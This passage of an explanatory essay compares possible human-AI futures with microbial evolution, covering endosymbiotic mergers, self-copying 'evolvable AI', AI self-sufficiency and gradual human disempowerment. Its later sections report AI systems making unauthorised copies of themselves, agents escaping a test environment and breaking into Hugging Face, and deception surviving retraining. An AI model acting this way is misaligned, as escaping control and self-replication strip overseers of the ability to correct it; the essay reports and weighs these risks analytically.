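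### Why microbes could persist

The simplest explanation for why these microbes survived is that many live where eukaryotes cannot, or on food that eukaryotes cannot use. *A global deep terrestrial biosphere core microbiome* reports that about 90 per cent of the mass of bacteria and archaea is deep underground. *Subsurface Life on Earth as a Key to Unlock Extraterrestrial Mysteries* describes microbes that tolerate temperatures up to 122 °C and water as acidic as pH 0, while no known eukaryote grows much above 60 °C. Some underground microbes do not depend on the surface for food, because they build their bodies from carbon dioxide with energy from chemical reactions. According to *Global Carbon Fixation in Earth's Subsurface Biosphere* (2026), nobody yet knows what share live this way.

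Biologists first detected the bacterium *Desulforudis audaxviator* in one such refuge, salty water three kilometres down in a South African mine. According to *Subsurface Microbial Colonization at Mineral-Filled Veins in 2-Billion-Year-Old Mafic Rock*, it has barely evolved for 55 to 165 million years. Few newcomers reached its habitat, and it did not need to change.

The microbes that were not absorbed probably owe their survival more to huge numbers than to fast reproduction. Bacteria in the laboratory can double in under an hour, but deep subsurface microbes take from several months to thousands of years to replace themselves, and SAR11 also grows slowly. There are about three billion billion SAR11 cells for every person alive, so a local disaster barely affects the group, and a useful mutation is likely to turn up somewhere in the population. SAR11 also consists of many types suited to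 different depths, temperatures and oxygen levels, so conditions that harm one may suit another.

A microbe that is numerous and lives differently from a newcomer can still be harmed by the newcomer's side effects. People do not compete with *Prochlorococcus* for anything, but they are warming the sea it lives in. Scimex's *Warming oceans threaten marine bacteria that generate 20% of Earth's oxygen* reports that, in computer simulations, its numbers in tropical oceans fall by 17 to 51 per cent by 2100, depending on how much the climate warms.

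### Which of these protections do people have?

People have no refuge like the deep rock. They live on the surface and need land, fresh water and energy, and data centres use all three. Agüera y Arcas told Bratton that the exponential growth of AI's energy use is more concerning than its present size. He guessed that computing could become about a thousand times more efficient, but allowed that exponential growth would use up even that gain. Ten doublings of demand would be enough to do so. He put more hope in new energy supplies, from fusion and the vast amount of sunlight that never reaches the Earth.

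A large new supply of energy would ease competition between humans and AI, whose needs only partly overlap. Computers do not need food, and a solar-powered data centre in a desert uses no farmland. But most of the microbes that survived already had their own source of energy, so they did not need the newcomers to find a new one.

People also share institutions with AI systems, which has no parallel in the microbes' history. SAR11 takes its food straight from the water. Most people have to earn money for theirs, and they depend on employers, markets and governments that increasingly use AI to do their work. Someone who lost their place in that system could not easily go back to living off the land. People are therefore more like the wild mammals than the ocean's bacteria, because a newcomer is moving into what they depend on to live.

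Numbers protect people less than they protect microbes, since there are only eight billion of us and a generation takes decades. But people can learn new habits within a few years, without waiting for a useful mutation. They also write the laws, own the machines and decide how much land and electricity the machines get, whereas no stem eukaryote or mammoth could regulate its competitor. People keep this advantage only as long as they control those decisions.

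The groups compared in the persistence claim also differ greatly in size. Logares puts the ocean's microbes at around 10 billion species, and the underground may contain up to a hundred times as many. "There are still bacteria" would remain true even if most of those species disappeared. People are a single species, so the proper comparison is with a single kind of bacterium, and the record rarely shows what happened to any one kind.

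Among the lineages that biologists can still count, far more coexisted than were absorbed. Only four bacterial lineages are known to have become organelles, and absorbed lineages are a tiny minority even when every known endosymbiont is included. But this count omits most of the microbes that died out, because they left no trace. When an existing group lived much like a newcomer, as the stem eukaryotes and many large mammals seem to have done, it usually went extinct if the two did not coexist.

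## Could people and AI merge in the way that cells did?

We can't reliably estimate the odds of people merging with AI from past mergers, but biologists have worked out what a merger requires, and we can compare those requirements with AI as it is now. They call the origin of the eukaryotic cell a transition in individuality, an evolutionary change in which things that once reproduced separately become parts of one reproducing whole.

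### What makes a new individual

Natural selection can act on a population when its members differ, when the differences affect how many offspring they leave, and when offspring resemble their parents. As Bourrat, Takacs and colleagues (2024) explain in *Individuality Through Ecology*, the members must therefore be separate from one another, reproduce, and pass on their traits. In a transition, a group comes to meet these conditions as a unit, as honeybee colonies do. Colonies differ, successful colonies produce new ones, and a new colony resembles the old one because a single line of queens connects them.

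The parts must also stop reproducing on their own, which is the first feature of a major transition that Agüera y Arcas took from Maynard Smith and Szathmáry. Mills and colleagues note that critics found the pair's list of transitions inconsistent, because its last entry, human language, did not make people parts of a larger reproducing body. AI could therefore be the ninth major transition, as Agüera y Arcas proposes, without people merging with anything.

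The biologist David Queller divided these transitions into two kinds. Fraternal transitions unite relatives, such as cells that stay together after dividing or the bees of a hive. Relatives share many genes, so the harder step to explain is how the group begins to reproduce as a group. Egalitarian transitions unite unrelated partners, as in the eukaryotic cell. Both partners can already reproduce, and the difficulty is getting them to reproduce together, so that the same partnership continues in the next generation. Despite the name, the partners can end up unequal, as the mitochondrion shows. They can also keep competing, and mitochondrial DNA still spreads at the expense of some cells. *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* requires only that conflict within an individual be weak.

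A merger between people and AI would be egalitarian, so it would have to tie together the reproduction of two very different things.

### Selection imposed from outside

Explanations of how groups start to reproduce can easily become circular, because selection among groups might produce a good way to reproduce but can't begin until groups already reproduce. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, Rainey (2023) answers that something outside the group, which biologists call an ecological scaffold, can supply the missing properties.

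In Rainey's example, bacteria in a pond need oxygen, which is plentiful only at the surface. They can stay there by growing as a mat around a reed. The reeds stand apart, so the mats remain separate. When a mat grows too heavy and sinks, cells from another mat drift to the empty reed and start a new mat that resembles their old one. Mats now differ, reproduce and pass on their traits, although no cell has evolved to make this happen. Bacteria that grow slowly but build a sturdier mat can outlast faster ones. If the mats later evolve their own ways of holding together and founding new mats, they no longer need the reeds. Biologists call this step endogenisation.

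For the paper, Dave Rogers and Ellen McConnell experimented with two strains of the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* that differed only in a marker that made one glow red and the other green. They filled 60 small wells with an equal mixture, which looked yellow. Every 48 hours they kept the 30 wells closest to an even mixture and used two samples of about 100 cells from each to start 60 new wells. In a comparison run, they chose the 30 wells at random. The green strain grew faster, so after 35 rounds of random choice it had taken over every well. When they chose by colour, the wells stayed yellow.

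Selection among groups can therefore keep two partners together when one would otherwise drive out the other. But Rogers and McConnell did not produce a merger, because they did the selecting themselves and the strains did not come to need each other. Rainey expects that continued selection would create that need. Suppose that only one new well in ten resembles its parent, and that a mutant red cell interacts with green cells in a way that raises this to one in two. Wells descended from the mutant's well would soon replace the rest. In mathematical models that Rainey cites, the partners evolved ways to correct an uneven mixture, and wells kept resembling their parents after the outside selection ended. Living partners have been less stable so far. Giger and colleagues' fungus lost its bacteria soon after the sorting stopped.

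### Devices passed from parent to child

Rainey suggests that in human life, laws and customs could play the role of the reeds. He first considers a fraternal transition. A government could assign people to closed groups, forbid them to have children with outsiders, and let only the successful groups split and replace the others. He rejects the idea because people would gain by breaking such burdensome rules, so the government would have to enforce them forever. The groups could sustain themselves only if a few members did all the reproducing, like queen bees, which he considers infinitely remote and horrific. Existing societies compete but do not leave offspring societies. He compares the spread of one society at another's expense to grey squirrels replacing red ones in Britain.

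Rainey thinks an egalitarian transition with AI would be much easier. People already reproduce and pass on their traits, so only the AI needs a rule of inheritance. He imagines a law requiring everyone to carry an AI device and parents to copy what their devices have learned onto their children's. Families already do something similar when they hand down old phones or share subscriptions. Each person and their device would then form a pair that resembles the parent pair it descends from. Copies of devices that helped their owners have more children would become more common, along with those families. The device would need its owner from the start, and Rainey expects selection to make the owner need the device too.

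Most animals inherit their mitochondria from one parent, so he suspects that copying from only one parent's device would work best. His main worry is that a state or a religious group could alter what the devices pass on and steer behaviour for generations.

One objection is that people have always lived with tools, and a hammer can also affect how well its owner does. Rainey replies that a hammer hardly responds to its user, while an AI system learns from a person and changes what that person does next, so people and AI could adapt to each other much faster.

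Selection on families would still be slow. The 35 rounds in the laboratory took 70 days, but 35 human generations take about 900 years. People may come to depend on AI within a decade, but through changes in habit rather than selection.

A greater difficulty is that software spreads easily outside the family. Whatever a device has learned can be useful to a neighbour or a stranger, and copying it takes almost no effort. Easy copying would favour systems that spread well over systems that help their owners, as with symbionts that often move between hosts. A law that allowed copying only from parent to child would have to be enforced indefinitely, and Rainey rejects the closed human groups because enforcement fails.

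### AI as the informational centre

In a September 2025 opinion article in PNAS, Rainey and Michael Hochberg imagine an AI system embedded in institutions across the world, "diffuse in structure, nonreplicating, yet unified in function" (quoted in Bownds, 2025, *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*). Competition and economic pressure could produce such a system without anyone having planned the whole. According to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, people would provide reproduction and energy, and AI would be the informational hub.

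In this comparison, AI would be the nucleus and people would be something like the mitochondria. The match is loose, because mitochondria supply energy but do not reproduce the cell, and their ancestor lost nearly all its genes. People in this scenario would still have children in the ordinary way and keep all their genes.

Rainey and Hochberg point to early signs of this integration. AI systems already influence whom people meet, which jobs they get and what education they can access. People train AI, and AI changes how people behave. As people rely on it for memory and decisions, they may find it harder to manage without it. These are signs of dependence, which is not enough for a transition. *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* describes how Yohay Carmel compared human societies with evolutionary individuals by size, division of labour, and whether their members could survive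 apart. People have become much more specialised and dependent on one another, but this has not made societies able to reproduce.

Natural selection also needs a population of wholes, and a single worldwide system would be the only one. Bownds takes the article to mean that cultures combined with different AI systems could compete, which would supply the variation. But these hybrids would face the same difficulty as societies, because one might expand and another shrink, as with the squirrels, without either leaving offspring.

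Hochberg considers such a transformation "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", because in many past transitions the parts lost their autonomy and more complex and stable forms of life resulted. However, the stability of the whole does not guarantee the stability of any one part. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, argues that even if people and AI came to evolve as a unit, they would need further kinds of organisation to become a single thinking individual.

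### Partners that people made themselves

The mitochondrion's ancestor had its own long history before it met its host, but humans made AI. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, asks whether a lineage could produce something and later merge with it. Most of what lineages produce stays part of an existing individual or its surroundings. A duplicated gene, for example, becomes one more gene in the cell. Tools and language change how people live but don't become partners in reproduction.

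Rainey's exceptions include cancers that spread between animals. One in dogs and another in Tasmanian devils each began as an animal's own cells, and now pass from host to host and evolve as separate lineages. These cancers remained parasites, but in experiments with microbes, cells that had exploited a group later became its means of reproduction.

Rainey considers three forms that AI could take:

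- **AI that lasts without reproducing.** Companies retrain and update such a system, so it keeps improvements without leaving offspring. It can change which people do well, but the combination of people and AI does not reproduce.
- **AI that reproduces by itself.** Its copies vary and evolve as separate lineages, which could form partnerships with people. Like other symbioses, these would need ways of controlling conflict between the partners.
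- **AI that families inherit.** This is the 2023 proposal, in which a stable rule passes AI from parents to children.

Rainey concludes that only AI that reproduces or is inherited could become part of a full evolutionary individual. The worldwide system in his 2025 article would persist without reproducing or being inherited, so it does not meet this later test. It would come closer if institutions allowed people to have children only when paired with a particular AI system.

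If a transition did take place, Rainey sees no reason to expect that people would control the result just because they started it. Selection acting on the merged whole would favour whichever part could best coordinate its growth, reproduction and information. People could be, "as the mitochondria, relegated to an essential but subordinate role". According to the Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026), Rainey is setting out the conditions for such a transition, not predicting one.

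The cell's history gives this warning some support, although the nucleus did not gain control on merit alone. Genes accumulated there partly because they moved mostly in one direction, and skills may likewise move mostly from people to AI. A company can record what an expert does and copy the resulting skill onto thousands of machines, but a person who wants the skill back has to spend years learning it. This imbalance could shift control towards AI long before any combination of people and AI began to reproduce.

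### How AI in 2026 measures up

Rainey classes today's large language models, the systems behind chatbots, as AI that lasts without reproducing. The table compares people who use these models with cells that contain mitochondria.

| Requirement | Cells with mitochondria | People with AI assistants in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate wholes that differ | Each cell has its own mitochondria | Many people share the same model, with some personal settings |
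| Wholes that reproduce | A dividing cell shares its mitochondria between its daughters | People have children, and companies copy models |
| Offspring that resemble their parents | Daughter cells inherit the parent's mitochondria | Children use whatever companies offer by then |
| Parts that reproduce only together | Mitochondria cannot multiply without the cell, and nearly all eukaryotes need them | People can have children without AI, and companies can copy a model whether or not its users have children |

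The comparison fails most clearly on inheritance. Bourrat and colleagues define inheritance as offspring resembling their parents more than they resemble other members of the population. If a daughter uses the same company's assistant as her mother, her assistant resembles her mother's, but it resembles every other customer's about as closely. Assistants that store notes about their users create differences between one person-AI pair and another, but there is no rule by which children inherit these notes.

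AI can affect human evolution without merging with people. If dating services that run on AI change who has children with whom, they change which genes the next generation inherits. Farming also changed which genes people inherited, though people and crops did not merge.

Some AI systems can now copy themselves. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026), a letter to PNAS, cites tests in which systems replicated without an explicit instruction to do so, and others in which they exploited weaknesses in computers to make unauthorised copies. This brings reproducing AI closer without making a merger any closer, because a program that can copy itself from one server to another needs computers and electricity, but does not need a particular person to reproduce alongside it.

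### Firms that copy themselves

Rainey's 2026 article also suggests that the reproducing unit could be a business. Businesses are separate, vary and compete, but they do not ordinarily reproduce. Much of what makes a firm work is in its employees' heads, and training new people takes time and money. If a firm's routines, knowledge and decisions were instead part of an AI system, its owners could copy the system elsewhere, hire people there, and have a second firm much like the first. Firms that were better at producing such copies would become more common.

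Schönfeldt's *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations* develops the same idea. AI agents could learn from their human colleagues and then copy their own code, and the copies would carry the organisation's structure. A firm that failed to earn enough could not copy itself. Schönfeldt expects the members of successful firms to become more specialised and more dependent on one another, and thinks political or religious organisations might evolve in the same way. The analysis is theoretical, and Schönfeldt calls its results preliminary.

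This route is the most plausible because it does not need a law about families and firms can multiply much faster than people. Firms that copied themselves independently would form competing lineages. Branches of franchise chains, which already open from a manual, do not, because head office usually controls them all.

A new firm of this kind would inherit its AI from the old one but hire its employees from the job market, and the children of the old firm's workers would have no special connection with it. Rainey expects these firms to select, train and keep people who comply with the AI system's routines. This arrangement is closer to that of *Euplotes*, the single-celled predator that repeatedly replaces its essential bacteria, than to that of the eukaryotic cell. People would then be less secure than mitochondria, which pass from one generation of cells to the next.

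Whether this counts as natural selection also depends on who makes the copies. Owners who choose which firms to duplicate and can close the ones they dislike are like animal breeders. Biologists and philosophers trying to forecast how AI itself will evolve disagree about the same question.

### A transition without a merger

In April 2026 Szathmáry, who helped to create the theory of major transitions, published a warning in PNAS with the evolutionary biologist Viktor Müller and the AI researcher Luc Steels about "evolvable AI", meaning systems that can undergo Darwinian evolution. In the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, Szathmáry says that without action there may be a new major transition in which such AI "will replace or at least dominate humans". In this transition, people would lose out to AI, as many large mammals lost out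 to people, rather than merge with it.

In the abstract reproduced in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, the three researchers distinguish between breeder and ecosystem scenarios. In a breeder scenario, people decide what counts as success and control which systems reproduce. In an ecosystem scenario, the systems copy themselves in an open environment, and those that copy themselves best become common. In experiments with simple digital organisms, cheating, parasitism and deception reliably appear even though nobody designs them, so they can be expected in an ecosystem scenario too.

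The researchers give several reasons to think that the controlled breeding of AI could give way to evolution outside human control, as in an ecosystem. Breeding cattle for milk and sugar beet for sugar made neither harder to control, but AI companies select for intelligence, the ability that lets people stay in control. Imperfect control favours whatever escapes it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. AI could also evolve much faster than living things, because it can pass on what it has learned and improve itself by design instead of relying on chance mutations.

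Evolving AI would not need to be cleverer than people to be dangerous. The rabies virus has no mind, yet it manipulates the behaviour of mammals. People and AI also need some of the same resources, so the researchers argue that an efficient self-copying system would eventually take some that people cannot live without. They want AI reproduction to remain under complete, centralised human control.

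### Domesticated or feral?

The Belgian philosopher Maarten Boudry thinks this danger is much further away. He and Simon Friederich had argued in *The Selfish Machine* that AI is domesticated, because companies select for obedient and helpful systems. In their view, it would become dangerous if it went feral and reproduced without human supervision, as the descendants of escaped dogs do.

In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry considers the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Müller and colleagues describe as edging towards an ecosystem. It uses a language model to modify a program that writes software, then tests whether the new version is better. The programs can therefore change how they themselves work, but Boudry counts people as the breeders because they chose the coding tests that decide which versions survive. He says the same of open models that anyone can modify, since medieval crops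 were domesticated even though thousands of farmers bred them without a central plan. If criminals select AI for hacking, he argues, the harm comes from what the criminals want.

Boudry also denies that intelligence makes a system harder to control. Chess programs have far surpassed the best human players and have never tried to escape. He thinks that when language models appear to deceive people, they are mostly continuing the kind of story they learned from human writing. Companies also retrain models that behave badly, so deception does not help a model spread.

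Boudry is right about who decides which AI systems get copied today, and this is the strongest part of his case. His chess comparison is weak, because a chess program can only play chess. Companies now select AI systems for the ability to write software and operate computers, which a system would need to copy itself. His point about retraining covers only the deception that companies notice. If their tests miss some, repeated retraining could favour the kind that is hardest to detect, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria.

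In their July letter, Müller and colleagues argued that breeders of complex AI can judge it only by how it behaves, and that tests of behaviour may miss rare but catastrophic failures. They also argued that when experts disagree about a risk to society as a whole, governments should prepare for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, replied that dog breeders also judged only by appearance and behaviour for thousands of years, and that excessive caution does harm too, such as the deaths from air pollution that more nuclear power would have prevented. The comparison with dogs is less reassuring than it sounds, because dogs cannot copy themselves across the world overnight, as AI might.

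Boudry also wrote that AI systems left alone would "just sit there impassively". That is no longer true of systems that work for long periods without supervision. A reader of the essay pointed to the OpenAI agents that escaped from a test environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and argued that the line between domesticated and feral had collapsed. The break-in shows that AI bred under human control can act outside it. But escaped AI evolves only if its copies multiply, differ from one another and pass on whatever helped them spread.

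If some AI did go feral, Boudry expects an arms race like the long one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with obedient AI hunting down the feral kind. He notes that parasites rarely exterminate their hosts. He admits that people are an exception among predators, because they drove many large animals to extinction, but thinks this was an unusual contest between one highly intelligent species and much less intelligent ones. That exception may be the most relevant case for people facing a more capable AI, and they would depend on their obedient systems at least matching the feral ones.

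Both sides agree that feral AI would be dangerous, and Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-copying agents. But nobody has yet agreed on how to recognise when breeding ends. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) want regulators to test a model's abilities and also assess whether the whole system around it can evolve. For that assessment, regulators would need measurable thresholds for replication, inheritance, variation and selection.

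## Would the larger system go on needing its human part?

A cell keeps its mitochondria because it needs what they do and has no more efficient way to do it. The oxymonads acquired another way and lost their mitochondria. If people became part of a larger system run mostly by AI, their security would depend partly on what they supplied and how easily the system could replace it.

### Electricity, chips and physical labour

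Mitochondria supply energy, but people would be a poor power source. A resting adult uses about 100 watts, all of it from food, and muscles turn only about a quarter of the energy they use into work. A power station could make more electricity by burning the same food. But people build and repair the power stations, chip factories and data centres that AI runs on.

AI is now increasing the demand for this labour. A shortage of skilled workers could slow the building of data centres, according to *AI data center boom hits a human bottleneck* (Killian, 2026). *America's energy sector will need 500,000 more workers by 2030* (Burleigh, 2026) attributes that need to AI and predicts that humanoid robots will fill the gap if too few people retrain. The shortage makes workers more valuable but also gives companies a stronger reason to replace them. Meta is reportedly testing robotic arms to maintain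 its AI data centres, according to *As If There Was Any Question About Data Centers Being Weak Job Creators* (Wilkins, 2026).

Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, described the point at which AI would need none of this labour in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence in January 2026. She calls an AI population "self-sufficient" if, were everyone suddenly to die, it could still run its power grid, mine quartz, turn it into chips and guard against dangers such as geomagnetic storms, and so keep copying itself indefinitely. Cotra thinks such a population might exist within five years and more likely than not will within ten.

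In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee told Cotra that he saw less than a 10 per cent chance that AI would stop needing humans within 20 years. His median estimate was 50 years, and he put the chance that it never happens at 10 to 20 per cent. His reasons are mostly physical. Human hands sense touch and control force far better than robot hands. A person can work for decades and heal from cuts, while a robot that breaks down every week costs too much to keep. Lee once saw delivery robots that seemed ready to spread everywhere, but they were still uncommon six years later. He expects companies to pair specialised machines with people who do the last 1 to 5 per cent of each job, such as loading parts or connecting cables in crawl spaces.

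Cotra thinks robots are limited more by their brains than by their bodies. Factories already make thousands of humanoid robots, and she expects better AI to make them useful. Lee says rapid growth in their numbers would suggest he was wrong, even if the robots were not very good.

Even now, AI does not depend on everyone. Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI systems takes tens of millions of people, about 1 per cent of the world's population or less. Lee can imagine AI making the decisions and telling workers what to do through earpieces a decade or more before robots match people, though he hopes people would refuse. Cotra worries about the point at which AI needs only hundreds or thousands of people, because a few people it had coerced or won over might then be enough. AI could therefore still need humanity even if almost every individual were replaceable, as a single mitochondrion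 already is in a cell with thousands.

### Judgement, law, bodies and backups

People also supply knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip factories, even with all the machines and textbooks. Thousands of workers know details such as which settings a machine needs. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because doing so is profitable, and that more capable systems could work out the rest by trial and error. AI's need for this knowledge may therefore be less lasting than a cell's need for mitochondria, because the cell keeps using up ATP while an AI system may need to learn a skill only once.

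People would remain the best source of information about what they want, since their tastes and circumstances change. They can also judge whether a result is good for them. But their information and judgment are valuable only to a system meant to serve people, so this value cannot explain why the system would go on serving them.

Legal authority is different because AI cannot take it over just by being better at the job. People and the organisations they form own property, sign contracts and answer for harm, and AI can do these things only if the law allows it. *How to Count AIs* (2026) favours a form of corporation for AI agents. In response to the worry that such corporations would control much of the economy, it points out that people could still vote, regulate AI, and tax its earnings and redistribute the money. This gives people real power as long as governments enforce the law and answer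 to voters.

In the merger that Rainey and Hochberg imagine, people provide reproduction. But having children produces more people, not more AI, so the system would need human reproduction only if it needed people for something else. For now, human bodies have the advantage of growing without a factory and repairing themselves, although they take nearly two decades to grow up. In the most speculative part of her forecast, Cotra thinks that AI might eventually bypass humanoid robots by developing microscopic machines that copy themselves.

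People in online discussions have also suggested that a powerful AI system might keep humans as a biological backup, because humans are good at surviving. A solar storm that damaged electrical equipment would leave human bodies unharmed, and people invented computers without AI. But people now rely on electricity for food and water, so a disaster that disabled the machines could also kill many people. The survivors might take decades to make advanced chips again. An AI system could probably protect itself with fewer resources by storing spare hardware and copies of itself underground, and even if it kept a human reserve, it would need far fewer than eight billion people.

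Keeping people in reserve would require planning ahead, which no cell can do. Natural selection cannot preserve a part because it may be useful one day, and genes that a cell does not use tend to decay.

### When institutions no longer need people

If AI replaces human work, people may lose influence over their institutions as well as their wages. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, governments and cultures have served people fairly well partly because they needed people to run them. People steer these institutions deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, but they also influence them simply by being necessary. This second kind of influence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been able to do without people. Kulveit and colleagues expect both kinds to shrink as AI does more of the work, even if no AI system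 tries to seize power.

Governments are the clearest example. They have needed taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and Kulveit and colleagues think this need encouraged them to build schools and extend political rights. Soldiers and police can also refuse orders. A government that was funded by taxes from AI companies and policed its citizens with machines would have less reason to listen to them.

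Countries that live on oil revenue are the nearest existing case. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) names Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as states that do not depend on their citizens' labour, and claims that most of their citizens live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments provide extensive public services. Kulveit and colleagues argue more carefully that such governments can use their wealth to buy loyalty, and that people who pay no tax take less part in politics. Oil states suggest that a government can look after people whose work it does not need, while giving them little say.

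Kulveit and colleagues make a similar argument about culture. Ideas that ruined the communities holding them have tended to disappear with those communities, much as a symbiont passed only from parent to offspring dies out with its host's line. AI could keep spreading such ideas without human believers. In the economy, companies that insist on close human oversight would lose business to companies that do not. Solving one problem could make another worse. For example, if governments shared out AI profits to replace lost wages, people would depend more on governments that had less need of them.

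People may start to lose influence while they still seem to be in charge. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines how people use chatbots, argues that people will probably compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. Companies may adopt those teams if they do better, even when their work reflects human values less faithfully.

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the researcher Tom Davidson replies that people would still own the capital. Wages might vanish, but the income from AI would go to its human owners, and governments could tax any AI systems that began to earn money for themselves. Davidson expects wealth and power to become very concentrated, but he doubts that everyone would lose power if AI did what its users intended. He considers this about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong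 goals. He also thinks that people could deal with gradual problems as they appeared, with AI's help, and that handing decisions to a trustworthy AI might be wise.

Davidson's reply is strong against the claim that all people would lose power, but it does little to reassure people with few assets. Ownership is only as secure as the government that enforces it, and formal authority can outlast real control. Britain's tax office is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, although the king does not decide how the government spends the money. But British monarchs lost their power partly through a civil war and a revolution, so their history gives only limited support to the idea that people would lose power without noticing.

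Davidson also found a version of the argument that was stronger than he had expected. In it, many companies compete to sell AI that flatters its users and plays down distant risks. Users come to believe that AI deserves a growing share of resources, because this belief justifies what they are already doing. People who disagree use AI less and lose influence.

The philosopher Petr Jedlička argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that such scenarios include feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the process. People organise, resist and change their minds, and the mere expectation of powerful AI could cause major conflict before it arrives. This is a good reason to doubt a smooth decline, but it does not show that the resistance would succeed. Kulveit and colleagues think governments could use AI to predict and stop unrest. Even so, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*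 (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have also lost every realistic means of regaining their influence, which is a demanding condition.

Matthew Barnett, commenting on Kulveit's 2025 announcement of the paper, questioned whether such a loss would be bad. He noted that aristocrats lost influence during the Industrial Revolution and that people do not generally regret it. But the aristocrats lost power to other people, in an economy that still needed human workers, so their case cannot show how people would fare in an economy that did not need their work.

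### Do people lose the skills they hand over?

People could also become more dependent on the larger system. Slonczewski compared skills that people hand over to machines with genes that moved from the mitochondrion to the nucleus. If the comparison holds, people should become worse at a task after a machine takes it over.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for this effect at four Polish medical centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy. From then on, the date of each colonoscopy determined whether the doctor had the AI's help. The team compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the change with 648 done without it in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

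The share of examinations in which they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the drop ran from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The drop remained after the team adjusted for patients' age and sex.

The study does not prove that AI caused the drop, because the team compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random to work with or without AI. The doctors also became much busier, as total examinations, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. This was mainly because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the centres took more patients from waiting lists. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, said in a comment published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that the workload might explain the result. Centres with the highest detection rates at the start also had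 the largest drops, which can happen by chance when an unusually good period comes first.

With AI's help, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations, still below their unassisted rate before they began using AI. AI may have made up for only part of a loss of skill, but a change in patients or workload could also have lowered detection rates both with and without AI.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of such deskilling only in the Polish study. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) has since reported a prospective trial with endoscopists of different levels of experience, a factor that the Polish study could not address.

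Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors had come to rely too much on AI and were less motivated and attentive without it. They cite an experiment in which people's eyes moved less during a colonoscopy when AI was helping, and another in which doctors reading mammograms did worse when they expected AI support. Lost attention should be much easier to recover than a lost gene, but the team did not follow the doctors long enough to learn whether their detection rate recovered.

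Skills that a generation never learns are a closer match for lost genes. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) describes "capability debt", which builds up when a company uses AI to maintain its output but cuts the apprenticeships, mentoring and review through which people become experts. Kulveit and colleagues add that people may stop training for a job before AI can do it, because they expect that it eventually will. If an expert retires without having trained anyone, the machine has the only working copy of the skill.

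*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) further argues that people who have lost such skills would eventually be unable to challenge AI's decisions, which would make the loss permanent. The argument is theoretical, and the Polish study supports only its first step, and weakly. But it is a problem for Davidson's plan to fix things as they go wrong, which needs people who can still tell when they do.

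### Foresight and speed

A host cell cannot plan to redesign its mitochondria. Evolution works with whatever changes arise, and cells at every intermediate stage have to survive. This may be one reason human mitochondria still have 13 protein-coding genes, since some of those proteins seem hard to import. An engineer could redesign the protein and the import machinery together, test them, and switch over when both worked. Companies can look for substitutes for human workers in the same deliberate way, and so could an AI system capable of planning.

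AI also changes much faster than cells did. Mitochondria and their hosts adapted to each other over many generations. Companies release better AI models within months, while schools, courts and pension systems take years to adjust. Progress is slower in the physical world. Lee points out that Waymo's self-driving software handled about 99 per cent of cases ten years ago, but the company still needs years to put driverless taxis everywhere. People may therefore lose their advantage in office work well before they lose it in mines or on building sites.

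But foresight could also protect people. Jedlička cites the argument in Roland's book *War and Technology* that an invention opens a door and people decide whether to go through it. Hospitals could have doctors do some examinations without AI to keep in practice, and governments could reserve certain legal decisions for people. The paper on token taxes proposes that governments tax AI before they lose the incentive to do so. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of the economy and the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, so that people can see their influence shrinking.

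Competition makes such choices hard to keep, because a company that retains human workers for their own sake may lose to one that does not. A protected role would probably last only if rivals had to follow the same rules. Davidson thinks leaders could agree on such rules because only a few countries and companies are at the forefront of AI, and they will deal with one another repeatedly. Such a role would still be less secure than the mitochondrion's, because people would have to keep enforcing the rules, whereas most cells would die without mitochondria.

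## Would being absorbed count as surviving?

Suppose that a larger system run mostly by AI absorbed people and still needed them. This would be good news under the merger model's assumption that absorption is better than destruction. The mitochondrion's ancestor survived absorption in only some senses of the word. It seems to be an encouraging example because its descendants live in nearly all eukaryotes.

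| Criterion | How the mitochondrion has fared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unbroken descent | Every mitochondrion comes from an earlier one, in a line about two billion years long | Very good |
| Number of copies | Often hundreds or thousands in a single human cell | Very good |
| Retained functions | Most still use oxygen to make ATP, but they have lost many other abilities, such as building a cell wall | Mixed |
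| Independence | Cannot live outside a cell, and in humans imports about 99 per cent of its kinds of protein | Very poor |
| Control over its own reproduction | Nuclear genes control most of its division and the copying of its DNA | Very poor |

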